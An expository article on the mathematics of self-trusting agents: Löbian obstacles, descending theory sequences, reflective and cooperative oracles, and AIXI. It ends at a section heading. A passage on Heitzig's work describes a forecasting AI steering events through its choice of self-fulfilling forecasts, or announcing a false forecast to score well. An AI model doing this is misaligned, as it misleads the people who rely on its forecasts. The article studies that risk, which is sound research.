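The paradox and the obstacle both arise from the assumption that a proof settles a question completely. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to replace this certainty with degrees of belief. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not.

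Christiano and colleagues gave the language a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. Their *probabilistic reflection principle* requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite accuracy, but not necessarily exactly, and this gap is enough to avoid a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 1". If the agent gave G a probability of 0.9, the principle would make it certain that the probability was between 0.8 and 0.95. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would be 1. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) must be 1. The agent is therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, which is false, but it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on,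 which makes its error smaller than any positive number. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities with this property exist, but their proof gives no method for computing them.

Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent using this system can still procrastinate, in almost the same way as an agent that relies on proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version of the argument for a related system. The agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pₙ is the probability that agent n or a later one presses the button. Agent n must press unless it is certain that a later agent will.

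Suppose that some pₙ is below 1. The probability that some agent later than n will press is at most pₙ, so agent n is not certain that one will, and it presses. But then pₙ is 1, a contradiction. Every pₙ must therefore be 1, so each agent is certain that a later one will press and can wait. If they all wait, the probabilities still satisfy every condition on them, because each depends only on the next.

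One suggestion in the post was to allow only goals for which actions in the distant future make little difference. An agent with such a goal loses value by delaying a task, and loses nearly everything if it delays forever. However, a participant in the discussion asked whether a flourishing civilisation that lasts for some finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. The suggestion rules out the goals of anyone who answers no. The suggestion also leaves open whether Christiano's system avoids the Löbian obstacle, which *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, lists as unknown.

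### A descending chain of theories

The simplest way to make step 3 provable, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already discussed, is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones, and set theorists often assume that one exists.

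An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can justify a successor that uses T₆. That successor can justify one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another successor in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only raise the limit to 1,000 rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares say the method may point towards something better but is not satisfactory in itself.

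Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a chain with no last member, which they called a waterfall. In its simplest form, each theory Wₙ consists of PA plus axioms stating that whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. The definition is circular because each theory refers to the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it.

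Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one of these theories is consistent". In PA + E, we can argue that some Wₙ is consistent. This Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves E, and therefore PA + E is consistent. Since PA + E proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore proves that E is false, and since PA is sound, none of the theories is consistent.

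In a consistent version, the extra axioms of Wₙ apply only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can check this for any particular n. If ZFC is consistent, the condition always holds, so each Wₙ still endorses whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove that ZFC is consistent, and so the argument about E no longer works. This version is consistent if ZFC is, but it is unsound.

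To see why, suppose each agent in the button problem has a provability oracle, and agent n presses exactly if Wₙ does not prove "some agent after n presses". We can prove this sentence in Wₙ. Agent n + 1 either presses or waits. If it waits, Wₙ₊₁ proves that a still later agent presses, and whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. Either way, some agent after n presses. Since every Wₙ proves this sentence, every agent waits, and the sentence is false. The same argument applies to any infinite sequence of such theories that a program can list and in which each theory fully endorses the next.

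### An infinite sequence of sound theories

An endless sequence of sound theories is possible if each endorses only some of what the next one proves. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, writes up a construction that she and Christiano found at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory is PA plus a single axiom:

> Sₙ = PA + "if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent"

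The condition on n keeps the waterfall consistent. If ZFC is consistent, each Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, although PA cannot prove this for all n at once. Because the index increases, an agent that moves from Sₙ to Sₙ₊₁ at each rewrite never runs out of theories.

The argument that S₀ is consistent starts in ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then codes a proof of a contradiction, so the extra axiom of Sₙ adds nothing to PA. Sₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and each earlier theory adds one more statement of this kind. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, down to S₀. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

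Suppose S₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this from the derivation of a contradiction in S₀. It would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, S₀ is too. Every later theory is then also consistent, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ could prove that it was. Since Sₙ also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, Sₙ would be inconsistent. The theories are also sound, since the only axiom that Sₙ adds to PA is true.

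A proof of consistency is less than step 3 requires, but it is enough for sentences of the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds". Fallenstein gives the goal of not destroying the world as an example. Suppose that Sₙ₊₁ proves "at every time, the world is intact", and that a finite calculation can determine whether the world is intact at any given time. If the sentence were false, the calculation would show that the world is not intact at some particular time. Sₙ₊₁ could carry out that calculation too, so it would prove a contradiction. Since Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can conclude that the sentence is true.

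The successor does lose some strength, because Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and Sₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But logicians measure the strength of theories with *ordinals*, numbers that extend counting beyond the finite, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. So from some point on, all the theories in the sequence have the same strength by this measure.

### What the restriction leaves out

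A consistent theory can prove the button goal, "Some agent presses the button", even when it is false. No finite calculation need show that it is false, because at every time an agent might still press the button later. An agent that uses Fallenstein's sequence can therefore rely on its successor to keep something from ever happening, but the consistency proof gives it no reason to rely on the successor to make something happen eventually.

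Logicians had studied similar sequences for other reasons. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the theorem that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. They also describe results that show how far trust of this kind can extend:

| Kind of claim about which each theory proves the next one right | Example | Can a program list an endless sequence of theories that are right about such claims? |
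|---|---|---|
| At every time, a checkable condition holds | The world is never destroyed | yes |
| At some time, a checkable condition holds | The button is pressed at some time | yes |
| From some time on, a checkable condition always holds | The light eventually stays on forever | no |

A different sequence from Fallenstein's can therefore cover the button, provided that a finite calculation determines whether a given agent presses it. The agents in the waterfall argument do not meet this condition, because they press when the oracle answers "no", which means that none of the infinitely many whole numbers codes a certain proof. The claim that one of these agents presses belongs in the last row of the table, where no sequence that a program can list will work. Łełyk and Walsh found that sequences too complicated for a program to list can sometimes cover these claims, depending on how one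 describes the sequence within arithmetic.

Fallenstein and Soares found another way to extend the restricted form of trust, this time to expected utility. They add up the utility from each future step, giving later steps less weight so that the total weight is finite. For example, if each step counts half as much as the one before, starting with a weight of 1, everything after the first ten steps can change the total by at most 1/512, or about 0.002. If an action is worse than the fallback by 0.01, calculating the first ten steps is enough to show it.

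The claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback can therefore be restated as a checkable condition holding for every number of steps. An agent using Sₙ can trust a successor's proof of this claim in Sₙ₊₁, as long as a program can calculate the utilities and weights. This variant rules out the original button goal because pressing later is now worth less. With these weights, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most ½, so the agent has no proof that waiting is as good.

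### Building the reasoning in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, tried to carry out this kind of reasoning in HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

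The project required a copy of HOL inside HOL. A formula of the *inner* logic is data, a tree of symbols that HOL4 can process, whereas a formula of the *outer* logic is a claim. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to be able to infer the corresponding outer claim from "the inner formula is provable", which is step 3 again.

Kumar and others had already proved that every provable inner formula is true in every *model*, meaning every way of interpreting the symbols that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a formula, build a model in which its symbols have the same meaning as in the outer logic, and produce a proof that the meanings match. If the inner formula is provable, it is true in this model, so the outer claim is true. Gödel's theorem still applies, so they had to assume something that the inner logic cannot prove, namely that a strongly inaccessible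 cardinal exists.

This allows one act of trust, because the inner logic cannot use the assumption again. To allow more, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a technique called *model polymorphism*. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The system could require every new version to keep the part that approves replacements unchanged, much like the copy rule in the chocolate model, but they wanted to let that part change too.

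Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof of this sentence:

> For every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

Given such a proof, the outer logic can conclude that C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update, so a system that must be safe for t + 1 updates needs v to be safe for only t more. Because both counts fall by one, the new version can impose the same requirement on the next. Slepnev's step rule relies on a similar count, in which the successor has to be safe for one generation fewer.

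To cover any number of updates, the initial verification must assume C(t) for every t. A stronger assumption from set theory, the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, provides a setting in which C(t) holds for every t.

The work revealed a difficulty that the theory had not predicted. Formulas in HOL can contain variables that stand for types of object, such as numbers or lists, and MIRI reports that these variables caused the most important problems. The code also cannot handle a formula about the type that holds the model.

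Fallenstein and Kumar proved the principle the operating system would need, but they left building a self-modifying system to future work. They also hoped to apply the method to proof checkers. An existing prover called Milawa can replace its own checker if the user proves that the new one accepts only what the old one could prove. Their method would require only a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could be stronger than the old one.

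### Copies, notebooks and earlier selves

An agent that uses an endless sequence of theories must change its theory at every step, even if nothing else about it needs to change. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that such an agent will want to rewrite itself each time it examines its own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can keep its code unchanged, but Yudkowsky objected that it still trusts its later self only because that self comes later and has fewer steps left to cover.

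The toy agents in *A simple model of the Löbstacle* all use PA. Each agent in a chain considers, in some order, whether to continue, quit or explode. An argument based on Löb's theorem lets the agents trust one another, but only if none of them has to consider exploding before it has correctly assessed continuing. This is because PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, in which case it would "prove" that exploding is a good idea. An agent that considers quitting first avoids the problem, since the worst a false proof could do is make it quit.

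An agent may also need to trust its past self. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem, runs short of memory and writes the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved the theorem. It still cannot conclude that the theorem is true, for the same reason that it cannot trust a successor's proofs. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent act in the same way on "P", "P is provable", "it is provable that P is provable" and so on. This would let it use the notebook but would not remove the original Löbian obstacle.

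A similar difficulty arises when an agent faces a hard choice and sees how an exact copy of itself acts in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so imitating the copy would save a lot of work. Model polymorphism does not allow this, because it lets the agent trust a copy's future decisions but not its decision in the situation the agent faces now.

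One commenter thought that the agent should still refuse to imitate. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action was safe and take it for that reason, whatever the action was. In response, the summary's author added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision by its own reasoning, not by imitating another copy.

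## Oracles that answer questions about machines using the same oracle

An agent that cannot prove its successor safe may still want to know how likely the successor is to take a given action. A halting oracle would be enough if the successor were an ordinary program. But a successor usually inherits its predecessor's tools, so it may consult the same oracle, and a halting oracle cannot answer every question about machines that use it. A more powerful oracle could, but if each agent needs a more powerful oracle than its successor has, the oracles must weaken with each generation. The same happens to agents' theories when each agent can trust only theories weaker than its own.

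*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle. The questions are about probabilities, and the oracle may answer some of them at random. According to *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), Fallenstein first tried to do this with a formal language that describes its own truths, and Christiano suggested using Turing machines instead.

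### Why definite answers fail

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes a simpler idea, an oracle that reports whether a machine outputs 0 or 1 and may report either number if the machine never halts. This oracle doesn't have to detect endless loops, so the usual argument about the halting problem does not rule it out.

Such an oracle still cannot exist, because a machine can query it about the machine's own output and then output the other number, much like the contrary machine that defeats a halting oracle. Kleene's recursion theorem gives the machine access to its own source code, which it needs for the query. This machine always halts, so it does not help that the oracle is allowed to give any answer about machines that loop forever.

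### What a reflective oracle answers

The machines in this construction can flip coins and consult the oracle. Let T be a machine that reads a history *x*, such as a record of past actions and observations, and outputs 0 or 1. The agent queries the oracle with T, *x* and a threshold *p*, a fraction between 0 and 1, to ask whether T outputs 1 with a probability above *p* after reading *x*.

In the version that Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses, an oracle is *reflective* if for every T and *x* there is a number *q* such that

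> P(T outputs 1 after *x*) ≤ *q* ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0 after *x*)

and the oracle answers as follows:

- If *p* is below *q*, the answer is yes.
- If *p* is above *q*, the answer is no.
- If *p* equals *q*, the answer may be random, with any fixed probability of a yes.

The oracle uses fresh randomness for each call, so a machine that repeats a query when *p* = *q* may get two different answers.

If T is certain to halt, the two bounds on *q* are equal, and *q* is the probability that T outputs 1. Otherwise the bounds differ. Suppose a successor outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. Then *q* may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If *q* is 0.38, the oracle answers as if the successor output 1 with probability 0.38 and 0 with probability 0.62. Of the 0.2 probability of not halting, it has added 0.08 to output 1 and 0.12 to output 0.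 *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes this as redistributing the probability of not halting.

The agent therefore always gets probabilities that add up to 1, but it can't tell from them how often the successor hangs. It could ask about a test machine that runs the successor and outputs 1 as soon as the successor halts. The test machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and never outputs 0, so its *q* may be anything from 0.8 to 1.

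The definition has to leave this freedom. Suppose an oracle counted every endless run as an output of 0, so that *q* always had to equal the exact probability of an output of 1. Let L be a machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above ½. If the answer is no, L outputs 1. If the answer is yes, L keeps asking until it gets a no.

1. If L outputs 1 with a probability above ½, every answer is yes, so L never halts and the probability is 0.
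2. If the probability is below ½, the first answer is no, so L outputs 1 and the probability is 1.
3. If the probability is exactly ½, the oracle may randomise. If it has any chance of answering no, L eventually gets a no and outputs 1 with certainty. If it has none, L never halts.

No exact probability is consistent with L's behaviour. A reflective oracle avoids the problem because it can assign L a *q* of, say, 0.7. L then runs forever, so the bounds allow any *q* from 0 to 1.

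An earlier, looser definition by Jan Leike and others lets the oracle randomise at every threshold between the two bounds. For the successor above, such an oracle might answer yes 40% of the time at a threshold of 0.35 and 70% of the time at 0.45, so no single *q* would describe its answers. Wyeth and colleagues use the stricter definition, which they also extend to machines with more than two outputs.

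An agent can also handle longer outputs one digit at a time by adding the earlier digits to the history. For example, four actions can be written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the successor's first digit is 1 with probability 0.6, and its second digit is then 0 with probability 0.5, it takes action 10 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

### Finding a probability by bisection

Each answer gives only a yes or a no, but an agent can find *q* to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Suppose *q* is 0.3:

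| Threshold | Answer | *q* must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | no | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | no | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | yes | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, and twenty to about a millionth. If a threshold equals *q*, the answer may be random, but either answer is harmless because *q* is an endpoint of both halves. The agent can never be sure it has found *q* exactly.

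Wyeth and colleagues note that the agent never runs the successor during this search. It needs only the successor's description, and a successor that takes a million years to choose an action requires no more questions than one that takes a second.

The same search can output 1 with probability exactly *q*. The agent flips a fair coin before each step. On heads, it asks the oracle the current question and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it uses the oracle's answer to halve the range and continues. With *q* = 0.3, the oracle answers yes at the second threshold, which adds ¼ to the probability of outputting 1, and at the fifth, which adds 1/32. Later thresholds bring the total to 0.3. This procedure halts with probability 1 even if the successor might not, and each output is at least as likely as it was from the successor.

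### A machine that contradicts the oracle

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

If *q* were above ½, the oracle would always answer yes, so M would always output 0 and *q* would be 0. If *q* were below ½, the oracle would always answer no, so M would always output 1 and *q* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be exactly ½, which allows the oracle to randomise. M outputs 1 when the answer is no, so if the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, then *q* = 1 − *r*. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question with probability ½.

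Changing the threshold does not help M. If it asks about 0.8 instead of ½, the same argument gives *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2. Asking twice does not help either. Suppose M asks about ½ twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are yes. The probability that it outputs 1 is then 1 − *r*², which must equal ½, so *r* is about 0.707.

A successor that tries to defy its predecessor's forecast can therefore make its output unpredictable, but it cannot make the forecast wrong. The predecessor correctly predicts that the successor is equally likely to output 0 or 1.

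### Why reflective oracles exist

The argument about M concerns a single machine, but a reflective oracle has to give consistent answers about every machine at once, including machines that query it about one another in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists. For simplicity, we treat each state that a machine passes through as a separate machine and leave out the history.

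Imagine two infinitely long tables. The *answer table* gives the probability of a yes for every machine and threshold. The *output table* gives a number for every machine, which will serve as its *q*. The output table must satisfy four rules:

- If a machine halts, its entry is its output, 0 or 1.
- If its next step is an ordinary calculation, its entry equals that of the state it moves to.
- If it flips a coin, its entry is the average of the entries for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
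- If it consults the oracle, its entry is a similar average, weighted by the probability of a yes in the answer table.

The answer table must give a probability of 1 when the machine's *q* is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. When they are equal, the table can give any probability. The only rule for a machine stuck in one state forever is that its entry equals itself, which is true of every number. This is how the proof allows freedom over machines that never halt.

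Given any pair of tables, these rules determine which pairs may follow it. We need a pair that may follow itself. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one under three conditions. First, the set of possible pairs must be nonempty, compact and convex, where convex means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Second, the set of acceptable successors of each pair must be nonempty and convex. Third, if a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their acceptable successors both converge, the limit of the successors must be an acceptable successor of the limit of the pairs.

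Random answers are needed to meet the last two conditions. As *q* rises past the threshold, the probability of a yes jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves a gap in the graph. Allowing every probability at the threshold fills the gap with a vertical line. For the machine M, the condition *q* = 1 − *r* is a sloping line that crosses this vertical line at *r* = ½.

The proof does not show how to compute the answers, although Leike and others later showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses Kakutani's theorem again to obtain an oracle for agents that learn.

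### Choosing the better of two actions

An agent also needs to use the oracle to decide what to do. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent that follows *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by the consequences they cause. The agent has a model of what would happen if it output 0 and if it output 1, and it assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1.

They define a test machine E, which runs the model once for each action. If the outcomes have utilities U₀ and U₁, E outputs 1 with probability

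> (U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2

The agent asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if no. On average, this probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility.

Suppose that action 0 keeps the present program, which is worth 0.8, and action 1 hands over to a successor that succeeds with probability 0.9. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If the successor succeeds in E's run, E outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.6. If it fails, the probability is (0 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.1. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent hands over. If the successor succeeded only 70% of the time, the overall probability would be 0.45 and the agent would keep its present program.

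The agent never runs E. To estimate E's probability by simulation, it would have to simulate the successor, which might be simulating the agent, in which case neither would finish. With the oracle, each asks one question and stops. The oracle's answer is certain even if one action is only slightly better than the other. If they are equally good, E's probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may pick either.

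When there are more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. Choosing among ten actions takes nine questions.

### When several answers are consistent

M's behaviour is consistent with only one value of *q*. A more obliging successor can be harder to predict. Suppose that a successor outputs 1 to keep a safety check and 0 to remove it. It asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above ½, and does whatever the answer suggests. Now *q* equals *r*, the probability of a yes, and three values are possible:

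- If *q* is 1, the answer is always yes, and the successor always keeps the check.
- If *q* is 0, the answer is always no, and the successor always removes it.
- If *q* is ½, the oracle may answer yes half the time, and the successor keeps the check half the time.

Each answer is correct if the oracle gives it. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix an oracle's answers to some questions and still find consistent answers to the rest, so there are reflective oracles of all three kinds. A predecessor that wants to keep the check will approve the successor with the first kind of oracle and reject it with the second, even though the successor's code is the same in both cases.

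An ordinary program that is certain to halt has only one correct *q*, because its behaviour does not depend on the oracle. For the obliging successor, the oracle's answer also helps cause the behaviour it predicts, so the successor's code alone does not determine a single correct *q*.

### Nash equilibria

The same problem arises in game theory when several people each try to predict the others. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may be *mixed*, which means it chooses among actions at random. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, because if either player's choice were certain, the other could exploit it.

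Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents that use the test machine to choose their actions always play a Nash equilibrium when their environment contains other such agents. Conversely, for every equilibrium of the game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The randomness in a mixed strategy comes from the oracle's random answers. The agents' models don't need to treat other players specially, because each player is another machine in the environment.

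Consider an agent and its successor, which must each choose a file format without seeing the other's choice. If both choose the new format, each gets a utility of 1. If both choose the old one, each gets 0.5, and if they differ, both get 0. There are three equilibria:

| The other's probability of choosing the new format | Utility of the new format | Utility of the old format | E's probability of outputting 1 | Each agent's choice |
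|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | new |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | old |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | new with probability ⅓ |

In the third equilibrium, the formats differ 4/9 of the time. Both agents would prefer the first equilibrium, but an oracle that puts them in the second or third makes no mistake, and neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The players' expectations match, and they agree on an equilibrium, because they all have the same oracle from the start. This does not explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle.

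Fallenstein and colleagues also worked in the other direction, building a game whose equilibria give consistent answers to a finite set of questions about machines, provided the machines ask only a limited number of further questions, all within that set. The question that M asks about itself becomes a game with three players. The *main player* chooses between a safe payoff of ½ and a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The probability that it chooses the second option represents the probability that the oracle answers yes. A *copy player* supplies the answer that M receives, and its contest with the third player forces it to say yes as often as the main player does. In equilibrium, both say yes exactly half the time. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find consistent answers to such a set of questions.

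### Cooperative oracles

Two agents that each choose their best response to the other will both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* is about whether agents with reflective oracles can do better than a Nash equilibrium.

The agents can cooperate if they follow a different rule, in which each cooperates with the same probability as the other. They can do this with the coin-flipping search described above. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each agent and mutual defection 1, and when only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate with probability *s*, each expects 1 + *s*. But every *s* from 0 to 1 is consistent with the rule, including 0, where both always defect.

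*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes choosing the reflective oracle that is best for the agents, which here means *s* = 1. A *cooperative oracle* still has to report the output probabilities truthfully, and the agents still follow their source code. The agents' preferences affect the choice only when several answers are consistent.

The natural standard would be *Pareto optimality*, under which no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. But every reflective oracle meets this standard if we count the preferences of all possible machines, because for each machine there is another that wants exactly the opposite. For example, a jailer who wants the two prisoners to serve as long as possible would be worse off if they cooperated.

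Garrabrant therefore counts only the machines on which a computation depends. One machine depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through other machines. The jailer depends on the prisoners, because his utility depends on what they do, but they don't depend on him. His preferences therefore don't affect which oracle is chosen for their game.

Garrabrant calls this notion of dependence clunky, because it is based only on which questions a program asks. If a prisoner's program asked about the jailer and ignored the answer, it would still count as depending on the jailer. He thought a better account of when one computation depends on another might lead to a better definition of cooperative oracles, but he stopped working on the planned series of posts.

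An oracle that is optimal in this sense always exists for finitely many agents that ask only about one another. But in some infinite chains where each agent asks about its successor, no single oracle is optimal for every agent, and the available theorem guarantees only a limit of a sequence of optimal oracles. In one such chain, which is much like the procrastination paradox, some agent outputs 1 under each oracle in the sequence, but that agent is further along the chain each time, so in the limit no agent outputs 1.

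A cooperative oracle also can't help when only one answer is consistent. Suppose one prisoner matches the other's probability of cooperating, while the other aims for a probability 10 percentage points below the first's, with a minimum of 0. Both rules can hold only if both probabilities are 0, so both prisoners defect. A cooperative oracle can also leave more than one answer. If the agent prefers that both use the new file format and its successor prefers that both use the old one, each outcome is best for one of them, and something else has to decide between the two.

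*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* points out that the first results on cooperative oracles used a different setting from the usual results on reflective oracles. The usual proof finds consistent tables of answers and outputs, as described above, whereas the proofs about cooperative oracles dealt with the players' strategies. According to the post, the proof that cooperative oracles exist can be transferred to the usual setting.

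### Answering with a set of probabilities

A cooperative oracle still chooses among the consistent answers, even though it chooses for the agents' benefit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to such choices in a related setting, where an AI system makes forecasts for people. He accepts that forecasts affect events, since people ask for them in order to act on them. But if several forecasts would come true once announced, the system could learn to serve its own ends through the rule for picking one.

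His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, so a high forecast attracts money and effort, while a low one drives them away. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. With no forecast, the chance of success is 0.4.

If we tell the system to ignore the effect of its answer, and it gives this 0.4, Heitzig points out that the forecast describes a situation the founder will never be in, because she is going to read the answer. In his worked example, announcing 0.4 lowers the chance of success to about 0.31.

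Rewarding the system for accuracy does not solve the problem either. A system that tries to minimise its expected squared error would avoid announcing 0.8 only because the result is harder to predict. Its expected error would be 0.16, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. It could do better still by announcing 0, which is a false forecast but makes both the chance of success and the expected error 0.05. This fits a general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when a forecast affects the event, the one with the best expected score is almost never one that comes true.

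Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, with no choice left to the system. Requiring only that the chance of success, once the set is announced, lie in the set does not settle which set to report. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set to report. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

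He therefore requires more. A reader may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so the set must contain exactly the chances of success that could result from acting on some part of it, including the empty part. To find the smallest such set, start with no answer and keep adding the results:

1. With no answer, the chance is 0.4.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so the set becomes {0.31, 0.4}.
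3. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing both values leads to 0.27, so the set becomes {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.4}.

The set can only grow, and a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest solution exists. In the example, this solution contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26, along with scattered values up to 0.40. If the forecast does not affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability. Heitzig also gives a version with rounded values that finishes in finitely many steps and whose result is never more precise than the exact answer.

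The smallest set excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the starting point is 0.4, and forecasts below 0.8 push the chance of success down towards 0.1. With a starting point of 0.85, the same method would give values between 0.85 and 0.9. The system no longer has a choice of answer, but the answer depends heavily on what would happen if it gave none. Heitzig also offers a variant that starts with both the starting point and all the forecasts that would come true. This variant gives every value from 0.10 to 0.90, which treats the three outcomes more evenly but is much less informative. He leaves open which version is better and how the system could estimate the effects of answers it never gives.

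Applying this method to reflective oracles would require changing the machines. The obliging successor's code covers a yes and a no, but it doesn't specify what the successor does with a set of probabilities or with no answer. A designer would have to specify both behaviors, and the one chosen for no answer could determine whether the smallest set includes keeping the safety check.

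## Predicting one's own later choices with a reflective oracle

An agent can ask a reflective oracle about a machine only if it supplies the machine's description. It may not have an exact description of its later self, which will have learned from future experience and may have been damaged. The agent can still assign probabilities to its later actions and revise them as it observes its own behaviour, which is called *self-prediction*. This requires a predictor that can learn the behaviour of agents as powerful as itself, which the standard theory of ideal prediction does not provide.

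### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of every program that could be producing it. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest description. After each bit of the sequence, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit. If one of the programs is producing the sequence, the predictor's forecasts converge to that program's probabilities.

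*AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, applies this method to an environment that responds to actions. At each step, AIXI sends an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be the environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also make the best choices later. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some.

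AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who has no reason to fear that the game will alter their brain.

### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

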